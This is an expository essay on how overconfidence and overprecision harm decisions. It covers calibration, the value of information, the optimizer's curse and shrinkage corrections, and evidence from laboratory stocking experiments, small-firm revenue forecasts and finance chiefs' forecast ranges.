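Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, reports that using estimated probabilities in the Kelly rule leads to overbetting, with more risk and lower returns. The usual remedy is to stake a fixed fraction of what the rule recommends. Betting half the Kelly stake would reduce the stake of the bettor who believes 70% from 40% to the correct 20%. If she had correctly forecast 60%, halving the stake would have cut her growth from 2.0% to 1.5%, which seems a reasonable sacrifice for the protection. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki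 (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, propose that investors instead add an option to the portfolio, and show in a simple model that this can make growth robust to errors in the estimates.

The case for reducing stakes is less clear when a bettor's errors are unbiased. Aldous and Bruss tried to improve on the plain Kelly rule for a bettor who makes such errors and knows their typical size, and found it difficult. But Metel got his best returns on horse races from a method that allows for uncertainty in the estimates and bets much less. An overconfident bettor has a stronger reason to cut her stakes, because she exaggerates her edge most on the bets where she stakes most.

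### Whether to look for more information

Overconfidence can also stop someone from finding out that she is wrong. Suppose the first grower, who pays £10 for protection, can buy a perfect frost warning for £6. The true chance of frost is 15%. With the warning, she protects the tree only when frost is coming, at an expected cost of £6 + 15% × £10 = £7.50, which is less than the £10 she would pay to protect it regardless. But if she believes the chance is 4%, she expects to lose only £4 by doing nothing, so she turns down the warning and leaves the tree unprotected. Her true expected loss is then £15, so her overconfidence costs her £7.50 instead of the £5 it cost when no warning was available.

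An overconfident forecast that leads to the right choice can still cost money once another option is available. Suppose a grower believes the risk to her tree is 60% when it is really 45%. If she can only protect the tree for £10 or leave it unprotected, she still correctly protects it. Now suppose she can also buy a perfect warning for £5 and protect the tree only when warned. She calculates an expected cost of £5 + 60% × £10 = £11, so she declines the warning and pays £10 for protection. The true expected cost with the warning is £5 + 45% × £10 = £9.50, so declining it costs her an average of 50p.

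Baron's *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* describes the best amount of search as a balance between the effort of searching and the chance that it will improve the decision. Overconfident people underestimate that chance. In the experiment reported in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, participants judged colours and could choose to see the display again. They chose to less often in conditions where they were more confident, even after the analysis accounted for their accuracy and speed. This shows that confidence guides search, which is sensible when the confidence is justified. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* noted that there was still little direct evidence on what happens when confidence is unjustified.

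Medicine offers some suggestive evidence. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, cite recent work in which highly confident physicians made more diagnostic errors and spent less time considering rarer conditions than their less confident peers. They also describe an older study by Stuart Oskamp, who gave clinicians information about one patient in stages. The clinicians' confidence rose substantially at each stage but their accuracy improved only modestly, so more information would not have done much to correct their overconfidence.

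Overconfidence about what the next piece of information will reveal has the opposite effect on search. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), the value of a signal that moves a person's belief from 50% to *p* is 1/4 − *p*(1 − *p*). A signal that should move her to 60% is worth 0.01. If she expects it to move her to 70%, she values it at 0.04 and may pay four times what it is worth.

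Reading too much into evidence can also be worse than having no evidence. Suppose a trader starts at 50%, sees evidence that justifies 60% and moves to 80%. She will pay 70p for a contract that pays £1 if the event happens, although it is worth only 60p. Without the evidence she would have refused. She loses 10p per contract on average, so her expected loss grows in proportion to the number she buys. A trader who moves only to 55% misses some good bets, such as a contract at 58p, but she never makes a bad bet because of the evidence. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) sets out the general result that people who overreact to information can lose an unlimited amount compared with having none, while people who underreact are never worse off for having it. In *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024), a counterparty can design a contract to exploit somebody who overreacts but not somebody who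 underreacts. These results favour reacting too little over reacting too much.

### Why calibrated forecasts are safe to act on

If the forecasts are calibrated, all these losses disappear except those that better information could prevent. When a calibrated forecaster puts the chance of frost at 30%, frost comes on 30% of those nights, so leaving trees unprotected costs £30 a night on average and protecting them costs £10, as the forecast implied. The same holds for every other probability she states, so no rule for turning her forecasts into actions can beat acting on them as stated. In particular, Qiao and Zhao (2025) point out in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that people who act on calibrated forecasts do at least as well as if they had known only the overall frequency.

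Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe the practical benefit of calibration as a division of labour in which forecasters needn't know anybody's costs and the people deciding needn't know how the forecasters work. A traveller in an unfamiliar city can apply her own umbrella rule to the local forecast without studying its history. Foster and Hart also describe a large online retailer whose buyers had learned to order more than its badly calibrated forecasting model suggested. When the retailer brought in a much more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra. Anyone replacing an overconfident forecaster should check for habits like this.

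Even a calibrated forecast can lead to avoidable losses. Suppose the grower gets a calibrated forecast of 8% for every tree, but half the trees are in a sheltered spot with a 2% chance of frost damage and half are in a hollow with a 14% chance. She protects none of them and loses £8 a tree on average. Protecting only those in the hollow would reduce the average cost to £6 a tree. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) separates losses due to miscalibration, which recalibration can remove, from losses due to giving different cases the same forecast. The extra £2 here is the second kind, so only a forecast that better distinguishes between the trees can recover it.

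Qiao and Zhao show that scoring forecasters by the largest loss anyone could suffer from acting on their forecasts can reward them for exaggerating their uncertainty. They prove that any measure that protects every decision-maker and gives good scores to accurate forecasts sometimes penalizes honest forecasters. This conflict largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities, as they probably do in most real settings, and Qiao and Zhao give a measure that works in that case.

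### What decision calibration requires

Full calibration requires every stated probability to be right, which is hard to achieve when a forecast covers many possible outcomes. Decision calibration is a weaker requirement. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that groups forecasts by the action they lead to and requires the average forecast in each group to equal the average outcome.

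Suppose half the forecasts that lead the grower to protect her trees are 60%, with a true chance of 45%, and half are 20%, with a true chance of 35%. Neither forecast is calibrated, but the stated and true chances both average 40%. If the forecasts below 10% are also right on average, the whole set is decision calibrated for her, but not for a neighbour with a threshold of 30%. He leaves his trees unprotected when the forecast is 20%, although he should protect them because the true chance is 35%.

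Kiyani and colleagues proved that somebody who knows only that forecasts are decision calibrated for her decision should act on them as stated, because no other rule would do better in the worst case consistent with what she knows. The true risk for the grower's trees with a 12% forecast might be 2%, with errors elsewhere in the group making up the difference. Protecting those trees would then be a mistake, but she has no way of knowing that. The proof assumes a limited number of possible actions and a decision-maker who maximizes expected utility.

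### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

When forecasts fall short of decision calibration, Kiyani and colleagues' method is to find the least favourable true probabilities consistent with whatever guarantee does hold, and act as if they were the forecasts. In a case simple enough to work out by hand, a correction has made the forecasts right on average within bands, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, but nobody knows whether the individual forecasts in a band are right. The best rule is then to act on the band's average. If forecasts in the lowest band average 12%, the grower should protect every tree in it, including those with a forecast of 4%. If only the overall average is reliable, she should ignore the individual forecasts.

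They tested a related rule on two data sets, in which a decision-maker chose how much capacity to provide for a bike-sharing scheme or how much to invest in Californian housing. The forecasts came from neural networks whose training leaves their errors roughly uncorrelated with the forecasts themselves, and the cautious rule relied on that property alone. Higher utility is better:

| Data and conditions | Forecasts as stated | Cautious rule |
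|---|---|---|
| Bikes, ordinary conditions | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes, worst case for forecasts as stated | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing, ordinary conditions | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, worst case for forecasts as stated | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Cautious decisions did 2% to 4% worse in ordinary conditions and 5% to 7% better in the worst ones. The researchers constructed the worst cases to hurt anyone who trusted the forecasts, so the gains show how much caution helps in those cases but not how often such cases occur.

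For a yes-or-no decision, Rothblum and Yona offer a rule that needs only a limit on how wrong the forecasts can be. Suppose the grower, whose threshold is 10%, knows that the true frequency is never more than 15 points from the stated probability. If she hears 5%, the true chance could be anything from 0% to 20%. Protecting the tree wastes at most £10, and leaving it unprotected costs at most £20 − £10 = £10 more than protecting it. These worst cases are equal at a forecast of 5%, so she should lower her threshold from 10% to 5%. If her threshold were 50%, the same limit wouldn't change it, because the two worst cases would already be equal there.

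The assumed limit on calibration error has to be realistic. Rothblum and Yona took a version of the rule that uses average calibration error and applied it to a model predicting deaths among 2,159 patients with brain injuries. The rule helped when they had built the model from few patients. It also removed the harm the model did to patients who had lacked oxygen, for whom the model was much worse calibrated. But when they had built the model from plenty of data, allowing for a large error made the decisions worse.

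### Better scores and better decisions

If how much harm an error does depends on the decision, a general accuracy score isn't enough to choose between two forecasts. Raeth and Ludwig (2025) tested this in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* by comparing the main numerical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model, on European weather in 2021. Each model produced 50 alternative forecasts per occasion, up to 15 days ahead. They measured general accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities such as temperature.

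Raeth and Ludwig then simulated people who always took the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast. In the frost task they chose whether to protect crops, with damage temperatures from −4°C to 4°C. In the heat task they chose whether to protect vulnerable people, with damage temperatures from 30°C to 38°C. In the wind task, a power company promised an amount of electricity in advance and paid a penalty for falling short. The study recorded what the decisions cost and the cost gap, which is the difference between the actual cost and the cost the forecast implied. For the stocking planner, who expected to pay £263 and should have expected £666, the gap was £403.

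| Task | Machine-learning model's cost gap, compared with the numerical model's | Its observed costs |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, 15 days ahead | From 19% smaller to 15% larger | From 15% lower to 11% higher |
| Heat, 10 days ahead, high temperatures | Up to 18% smaller | Up to 9% lower |
| Wind, 1 day ahead | Similar, but smaller under the heaviest penalty | Slightly lower |

The two models had about equal general scores for heat and for frost 15 days ahead. But the machine-learning model was clearly better for hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, and worse for delicate ones. In the wind task, its general score a day ahead was slightly worse, but its forecasts led to slightly cheaper decisions. The general score gives equal weight to errors at every temperature or wind speed, while a grower cares mainly about errors near the temperature that kills her crop.

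The percentages for frost and heat are the extremes across many combinations of costs and temperatures, and Raeth and Ludwig made up the cost functions because they could find no published ones. They also calculated the cost gap separately for every forecast, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast can show a gap. For example, a 30% chance of losing £100 implies a cost of £30, but the outcome is either nothing or £100. The observed costs are better evidence, and they too changed which model did better. A grower choosing between the two models could apply her own costs to a few years of past forecasts and see which would have left her with more money.

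## Choosing the option with the best forecast

Firms often forecast several options and choose the one with the highest forecast. Even if each forecast is unbiased, the forecast for the chosen option will be too high on average, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

Suppose a firm can launch one of ten products. Their true sales follow a bell curve with an average of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 100. The firm's forecasts also contain noise, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 100:

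**forecast = true value + noise**

True sales and forecast errors each have a standard deviation of 100 units, and their variances add, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of about 141. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest forecast averages about 1,218 units, 218 above the mean of 1,000. Half the variance in the forecasts comes from noise, so on average half of that 218-unit difference is noise too, and the chosen product will actually sell about 1,109 units.

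The firm is still right to launch this product, since one picked at random would sell only 1,000. The best of the ten would sell 1,154 on average, so the firm loses about 45 units by sometimes picking the wrong one. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) points out that this loss depends only on which option the firm picks, not on how much it expects that option to sell. The overestimate of 109 units causes harm later, when the firm decides how much stock to make or how many people to hire.

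The size of the overestimate depends on the number of options and the amount of noise:

| Products | Standard deviation of noise | Winner's forecast | Its actual sales | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,080 | 1,040 | 40 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,172 | 1,138 | 34 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,218 | 1,109 | 109 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,344 | 1,069 | 275 |
| 50 | 100 | 1,318 | 1,159 | 159 |

Adding options raises both the forecast and the actual sales of the chosen option, while adding noise raises its forecast but lowers its actual sales. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula for the overestimate with bell curves. It is the standard deviation of the noise, multiplied by √(1 − *r*) and by the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. Here *n* is the number of options, and *r* is the reliability of the forecasts, the share of their variance that comes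 from real differences.

The problem doesn't depend on forecast errors following a bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's forecast is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its forecast minus its true value is at least as large. Because the best option's forecast is unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best option and therefore at least zero for the chosen one.

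### Correcting the winner's forecast

The remedy is shrinkage, which moves each forecast towards the average of comparable options:

**corrected forecast = average + *r* × (forecast − average)**

***r* = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)**

In the example *r* is 1/2, so the winning forecast of 1,218 becomes 1,109, which is what the product will sell on average. The overestimate grows with the number of options, but the formula doesn't need to include that number, because more options produce a higher winning forecast and a higher forecast gets a larger correction. Products with a forecast of 1,218 sell 1,109 on average, whether or not they had the highest forecast.

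If all the forecasts are equally noisy, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, but it can change the choice when some are noisier than others. Suppose again that true sales average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100. Product A has a forecast of 1,150 with a noise standard deviation of 50, and product B has a forecast of 1,200 with a noise standard deviation of 150. Shrinkage takes A to 1,120 and B to about 1,062, so the firm should launch A. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that choosing by correctly shrunk forecasts does at least as well on average as choosing by raw ones.

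The correction has to use roughly the right average and spread for the true values. If the firm believed that true sales had a standard deviation of 200 when it was really 100, it would set *r* at 0.8 and expect sales of 1,174, still 65 too many. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* complained that it wasn't obvious what to assume about the true values. One answer is to estimate their average and spread from all the options, including the rejected ones. *SAGE* (2026) did this for a system that repeatedly tests variants of an AI model's instructions and keeps the best scorer. Adding up the winners' measured gains gave an overly optimistic improvement of 29.4%. The correction was large because the measurement noise was larger than the estimated spread of true gains.

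The formula also assumes a bell curve, so if a few options are truly exceptional, it will shrink their forecasts too far. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments, which should help here.

A firm deciding whether to replace a current policy can use the same correction to set a hurdle for new ones. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, considers a current policy known to be worth 100, when new policies average 90 with a standard deviation of 15. If estimates of new policies have a noise standard deviation of 15, a new policy's estimate should exceed 110 before the firm adopts it. If the noise standard deviation is 40, the estimate should exceed 171. Managers who seem timid because they insist on such hurdles may just be allowing for noise. The argument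 depends on knowing the current policy's value. If that value were as uncertain as the value of the alternatives, the extra hurdle would disappear.

### The idea's history

Economists encountered the problem in capital budgeting, where firms choose investments. Rasmusen recounts that Brown, in *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates* (1974), noticed that the estimates for adopted projects will look overoptimistic because firms don't adopt projects with low estimates. The point was slow to spread. In a 1987 survey that Rasmusen cites, 80% of financial officers at large American firms thought that revenue forecasts for proposed investments were too high. Of these, 37% thought the exaggeration was deliberate and 36% blamed inexperience. Selection could also have made honest, experienced forecasters look too optimistic about the projects that firms adopted.

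James Smith and Robert Winkler gave the problem its usual name in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They cited Brown, showed how large the disappointment can be and proposed shrinkage as the remedy, describing it as a disciplined form of scepticism. The statistician Andrew Gelman had a similar idea at about the same time and recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that his article came out a year after theirs.

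The name echoes the winner's curse in auctions, where several bidders estimate the value of one item and whoever overestimates it most tends to win. The optimizer's curse can occur with just one forecaster estimating the value of several options. Arbuzov shows that if one of ten bidders knows an item's exact value and the other nine make unbiased errors, the informed bidder will win only about once in 500 auctions, because all nine others have to guess too low.

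### Whether people allow for it

In principle, people could choose the option that looks best and then lower their expectations of it. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* (Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, 2018) reports four studies that tested whether students and managers do this. In one, described in Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, participants looked at details of recently sold houses, picked the one they thought had sold for the most and estimated its price. They overestimated it significantly, compared with estimates for single houses that the researchers had assigned at random.

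In a later experiment, participants overestimated the houses they would go on to choose even before choosing them. This supports the selection explanation, which doesn't depend on people inflating an estimate to feel good about a choice they have already made. The studies also used job candidates' scores and jars of money. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants' estimates were generally unbiased when they judged options separately, but they overestimated the best option in a set. The overestimates were larger when there were more options, when the options' values were more uncertain and when their true values were closer together, as the theory predicts.

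Feiler and Tong (2022), in *From Noise to Bias*, extended the idea to firms that pick a new product, forecast its demand and decide how much to make. They use "overconfidence" to mean overestimation of demand, but their explanation starts from overprecision. In their model, people receive imperfect information about demand and add noise of their own when they interpret it. They then use that interpretation as their forecast, without allowing enough for its uncertainty. These forecasts are right on average for products considered in isolation, but too high on average for the products people choose to launch.

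Feiler and Tong tested the model in five experiments. To check that noise in interpretation was the cause, they varied how complicated the information was without changing how much it revealed about demand. More complicated information led to noisier forecasts and larger overestimates for the chosen products. This gives firms a reason to simplify the information they give forecasters, even when a perfect analyst could learn the same facts from either version. If complicated reports doubled the noise in the ten-product example from 100 to 200, the chosen product's forecast would rise by 126 units and its actual sales would fall by about 40.

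### When a random choice earns more

*From Noise to Bias* reports that, under certain conditions, picking a product at random can earn more than letting people choose. To see how this can happen, suppose two products will each sell 100 units. The forecast for each is equally likely to be 80 or 120, independently of the other, and the planner makes as many units as she forecasts. A unit costs £8 to make and sells for £10. Making 80 earns £160, but making 120 earns only £40, because 20 units go unsold.

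A manufacturer has to choose between two equally good products. Each product's forecast is independently 80 or 120 units, with equal probability, and she makes as many units as the forecast for the product she chooses. If she chooses at random, her average profit is £100. If she chooses the product with the higher forecast, her average profit falls to £70, because there is a 75% chance that at least one forecast is 120, and she therefore makes too many units more often.

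This result depends on both the costs and the similarity of the products. If a unit cost £2 to make instead of £8, her own choice would earn £730 on average and a random one £700, because making too many would then lose less money than making too few. Her choice would also do better if a unit still cost £8 but one product were going to sell 70 units and the other 130. Forecasts that miss by 20 in either direction would always rank those products correctly, and she would earn £160 on average, compared with £100 for a random choice.

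Firms should still choose the product with the best forecast rather than pick one by lottery. Feiler's advice is "Pick the one that looks best, then curb your expectations for it." In the original example, a planner who knew that such products usually sell about 100 units could shrink her forecast all the way to 100 and earn £200.

### A second forecast for the chosen option

Feiler and Tong found that a second, independent forecast for the chosen product can greatly reduce the overestimate, even when both forecasters have the same information. The second forecaster's noise did not affect the choice, so it is as likely to lower the forecast as to raise it. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives the proof for a second estimate that is unbiased and fully independent of the first.

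In the two-product example, suppose the planner picks the higher forecast and then asks a colleague for a forecast, which is also equally likely to be 80 or 120. Using the colleague's number alone raises her average profit from £70 to £100. Averaging the two numbers raises it to £135 because large misses become less common, although the combined forecast is still 5 units too high on average.

A colleague who reads the same information can't correct errors in it. In the ten-product example, suppose half the variance of the noise comes from flawed market research and half from the analyst's interpretation. Errors in the research then add about 54 units to the winning forecast of 1,218, and errors in interpretation add another 54. A colleague reading the same research would forecast about 1,163 on average. Only forecasts based on new research with independent errors would average the correct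 1,109.

Errors affect the choice when they favour one option over another. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing the same oil field, all based on one estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, it inflates the value of every plan but may have little effect on their ranking. Such shared errors reduce the optimizer's curse, but they can still make the whole project look better than it is, and comparing the plans won't reveal that.

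The second forecast also loses its advantage if the firm uses it to choose again. If the firm collects second forecasts for all ten products and launches the one with the highest average, the averages will be less noisy, but the winner's average will still be too high. To get an unbiased figure, the firm has to set aside some evidence that it doesn't use to choose.

Online experiments face the same trade-off. A company that tests several versions of a web page can use half the data to choose a version and the other half to estimate its effect, but this makes the choice less reliable. Cross-fitting, a more elaborate method, reuses the data by swapping the roles of the parts. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting removed bias best when the versions were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when the differences were large. They also warn that a correction can make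 the estimate more variable, so a company may no longer be able to tell whether the winner is better than its current page.

### Forecasters who called the big hit

Choosing a forecaster because of one spectacular success can be a mistake for a similar reason. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct forecast of an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to what they see are more likely to make extreme forecasts. They are therefore also more likely to have forecast an extreme event when one happens.

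Suppose two analysts forecast sales of many new products, which again average 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 100. Both get the same reading for each product, with a noise standard deviation of 100. The careful analyst shrinks each reading halfway towards 1,000, as the formula requires, while the excitable one reports it unchanged. About one product in 44 is a big hit, meaning that it sells more than 1,200 units.

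| | Careful analyst | Excitable analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Share of big hits forecast in advance | 6% | 64% |
| Share of products forecast to be big hits | 0.2% | 8% |
| Mean squared error | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The excitable analyst correctly predicts ten times as many big hits as the careful one, although she has no additional information and her mean squared error is twice as large. About 82% of the products she expects to be big hits turn out not to be. An employer who remembers only the correctly predicted hits will therefore hire the less accurate analyst.

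Denrell and Fang supported their model with two laboratory experiments and with professional forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes the published forecasts as quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. Forecasters who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, but the admiration went to those whose contrarian forecasts proved right once or twice, even though they were wrong more often than not. A critic on the blog Daily Speculations objected that the data covered only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. That is a reasonable complaint about the field evidence, since conventional wisdom might do worse in a period with more upheaval, but it doesn't affect the logic of the model.

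An extreme forecast can also come from better information. If a third analyst had evidence with very little noise, she would predict most of the big hits without many false alarms. To tell her apart from the excitable analyst, an employer needs to see all their forecasts, including the predicted hits that failed.

Even a complete track record will overstate a forecaster's skill if an employer picks it because it is the best of many. Suppose twenty forecasters are equally skilled, and each answers 50 different questions with a 70% chance of being right on each. The best record will show about 82% correct on average, through luck alone. The employer should expect the winner to get 70% of the next questions right. Employers can shrink track records in the same way as sales forecasts.

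### When the correction matters little

The optimizer's curse is small when there are few options, when the forecasts contain little noise or when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler illustrate the last case with three options whose true values are equally spaced. The overestimate below is in standard deviations of the noise:

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the noise | Overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best |
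|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original article. Because of a simulation error, the original reported an overestimate of only 0.22 at a gap of 1, which made the curse appear to fade much faster than it does. Someone with a 73% chance of choosing the best option still has a sizeable overestimate to correct.

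The problem can arise even when decision-makers see only one proposal. If a department sends its head office the best of ten ideas, the head office sees one forecast, but the department has already selected it from ten. The same happens when a firm considers proposals one at a time and approves those whose forecasts exceed a hurdle. The size of the correction should reflect the pool the proposal came from, not the number of proposals that reached the meeting.

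Forecasts that somebody has already shrunk need no further correction. Shrinking the 1,218 forecast once gives the correct 1,109, but shrinking it again would give 1,054. This can easily happen if an analyst discounts her forecast and her manager, suspecting optimism, discounts it again. The firm can compare past forecasts for the options it chose with how those options turned out to see whether any overestimate remains.

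## Measured losses in firms, markets and experiments

The best evidence that overconfidence damages decisions would come from randomly varying how certain people are and comparing what their choices earn. Laboratory experiments come closest. Researchers studying real firms and investors usually observe only part of the sequence from forecast to decision to financial result, and economists often use a model to estimate the rest.

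### Stocking experiments

In *Overconfidence in Newsvendor Orders* (2013), Ren and Croson tested whether people order the wrong amount of stock because they underestimate how much demand varies. The overprecise planner described earlier ordered 1,192 units when she should have ordered 1,384. If the costs were reversed, so that an unsold unit cost £9 and a missed sale £1, she should order 616 units but would order 808. *The overconfident newsvendor* (2017) derives that overprecise planners generally order too little of very profitable products and too much of barely profitable ones, and that their error is proportional to their overprecision.

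Ren and Croson's first experiment measured the precision of each participant's beliefs and compared it with their orders. Participants who were more overprecise placed more biased orders, and overprecision explained almost a third of the ordering mistakes. Something else could still have caused both, since someone who is bad with numbers might give poor ranges and place poor orders. In the second experiment, Ren and Croson therefore randomly assigned some participants to a procedure that reduces overprecision. These participants became less overprecise than a control group, and their orders were less biased. This is the strongest evidence that overprecision itself changes choices, although the procedure may also have helped in other ways, such as making people think harder about demand.

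About two-thirds of the ordering mistakes had other causes. *Decision bias in the newsvendor problem with a known demand distribution* (2000) had already reported biased orders from people who were told exactly how demand varied and so had no need to estimate it. Planners may still place biased orders after a firm corrects their ranges, so it is safer to calculate the order from the corrected range.

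### Paid sales forecasts from 6,594 firms

Students in a laboratory may take less care than people forecasting their own sales. For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (2025), Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher surveyed 6,594 American firms that used the same large payments company. The median firm had two employees and annual revenue of $72,000, and nearly all the respondents had founded the business. In ten waves between 2019 and 2024, respondents made 18,060 forecasts of their revenue through the payments company over the next three months. At first, a forecast within 10% of the actual figure earned $25. The researchers could check every forecast against the payments company's records rather than rely on owners' memories.

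Only 18% of the forecasts came within 10% of actual revenue. For owners who received no help from the researchers, the share was 17.4%, and they would have done about two percentage points better by repeating the previous quarter's revenue. Owners overestimated their accuracy, putting their chance of coming within 10% at 63% on average in the one wave that included the question.

The forecasts were too high by 16% on average. Bloom and colleagues divide each error by the average of the forecast and the actual figure, so an owner with the average error and revenue of $100,000 would have forecast about $118,000. This overestimation accounts for only about 3% of the mean squared error, since the square of the average error is 0.027 and the mean squared error is 0.812.

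Differences between owners mattered much more. Among the 457 firms that made at least eight forecasts, average errors ranged from −37% at the 10th percentile to +51% at the 90th. Bloom and colleagues attribute 30% of the variation in errors to lasting differences between firms. That is probably an overestimate, because with about nine forecasts per firm, luck alone would make such differences appear to explain about 11%. But errors tended to repeat. If one owner's last forecast was 10 points higher than another's, relative to actual revenue, their next forecast was typically 2.6 points higher.

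To measure overprecision, the researchers asked owners in the last six waves for three or five revenue scenarios, from lowest to highest, with a probability for each. The variance of these stated distributions was just under half the true variance, which makes the standard deviation about 30% too small. (Bloom and colleagues also describe the standard deviation as about 50% too small. Both figures can't be right, since halving the standard deviation would cut the variance to a quarter.)

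Revenue fell below the lowest scenario or above the highest 39% of the time. Even a calibrated owner would have some misses. If her lowest scenario is the midpoint of the worst 25% of possible outcomes and her highest is the midpoint of the best 25%, revenue will fall outside that range 25% of the time. The owners' 63% estimate of their own success is easier to interpret and further from the truth.

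The results were worse than researchers expected. Bloom and colleagues asked 53 of them, mostly economists, to predict the results. On average, the researchers expected that 47% of forecasts would come within 10%, that the average overestimate would be 9.6%, and that only 19% of outcomes would fall outside the scenarios. They may have been thinking of large companies, which have supplied most of the earlier evidence and often employ professional forecasters.

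### Four attempts to improve the forecasts

Bloom and colleagues also ran four randomized trials with these firms, each testing a different explanation for the poor forecasts:

- **Data:** some owners had to open the payments company's free dashboard and look up their recent revenue before forecasting.
- **Rewards:** the prize for an accurate forecast varied at random from nothing to $400.
- **Training:** some owners practised on graphs of up to ten hypothetical businesses, and saw a suggested forecast after each attempt.
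- **Scenarios:** some owners answered the question about lowest and highest revenue just before making their main forecast, instead of just after it.

| Trial | Average overestimate | Forecasts within 10% | Revenue outside the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 3.7 points lower | 2.0 points higher | 3.3 points lower |
| Rewards, per extra $100 | 1.9 points lower | 0.9 points higher | No clear change |
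| Training | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Scenarios | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

None of the four had a detectable effect on forecasts in the next wave.

The dashboard was the only treatment that reduced overprecision. Bloom and colleagues calculate that checking it earned owners about $300 an hour in extra prizes, assuming that the lookup took 20 seconds. The dashboard added about 45 seconds to the survey, and counting all of that time would give about $133 an hour. They conclude that owners neglect the dashboard because they trust their own judgment too much. This is plausible, but many owners may never have noticed the gain, which was only about $1.66 per forecast and was paid months later, only to the winners.

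Monetary rewards reduced owners' optimism but not their overprecision. The largest rewards removed roughly three-quarters of the average overestimate and about doubled the time owners spent on the forecast. Owners can evidently produce less optimistic forecasts when they have a reason to. The lack of effect on the range of their scenarios is harder to interpret, because the prize depended only on the central forecast and gave them no reason to widen that range.

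The economists were surprised that training failed, because they had expected it to work best, raising the share of accurate forecasts by 10.9 points. Errors in the exercises fell by about half between the first business and the last, but owners' forecasts for their own firms didn't improve. The economists had also expected the scenarios to add 9.3 points. Bloom and colleagues take the result to mean that owners' errors don't come from ignoring extreme outcomes. That seems too strong, because both groups answered the same scenario question within a few minutes of each other. The trial shows that the order of the questions made little difference, but a more demanding exercise might still help.

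Firms with more accurate forecasts were larger, grew faster and were more likely to survive, but this doesn't show how much forecast errors harmed the others, because a capable owner might both forecast well and run the business well. Firms that had been too optimistic also employed more people afterwards, which may mean that they hired too many. Bloom and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of accuracy by using only the differences in accuracy that came from randomly assigning the dashboard and the rewards. Their estimates suggested that accuracy improved business results, but the trials changed accuracy too little for the estimates to be reliable.

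### Finance chiefs' ranges and company policy

Larger companies employ specialists but are still prone to overprecision. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market's return over the next year, mostly from chief financial officers. Each forecast gave a range, with a 10% chance that the return would be lower and a 10% chance that it would be higher. The actual return fell within these 80% ranges only 36% of the time.

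The forecasts covered about ten years of a single market, so the hit rate depends heavily on a few turbulent episodes. But two other results make bad luck an unlikely explanation for the low hit rate. Even in the calmest quarters, the ranges contained the return only 59% of the time. The ranges also averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than 42.2 points.

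Boutros, Bendavid and colleagues, in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual finance chiefs over 12 years and found that they widened their forecast ranges considerably after the market return landed outside them. Their forecasts of the return were right on average, so they showed overprecision without overestimation.

Ben-David and colleagues also found that executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market tended to give narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. When an executive's one-year ranges were narrower by one standard deviation, the company's debt was higher by 1.3% of its assets. The average company's debt was 22.5% of its assets. Companies whose executives gave narrow ten-year ranges invested slightly more.

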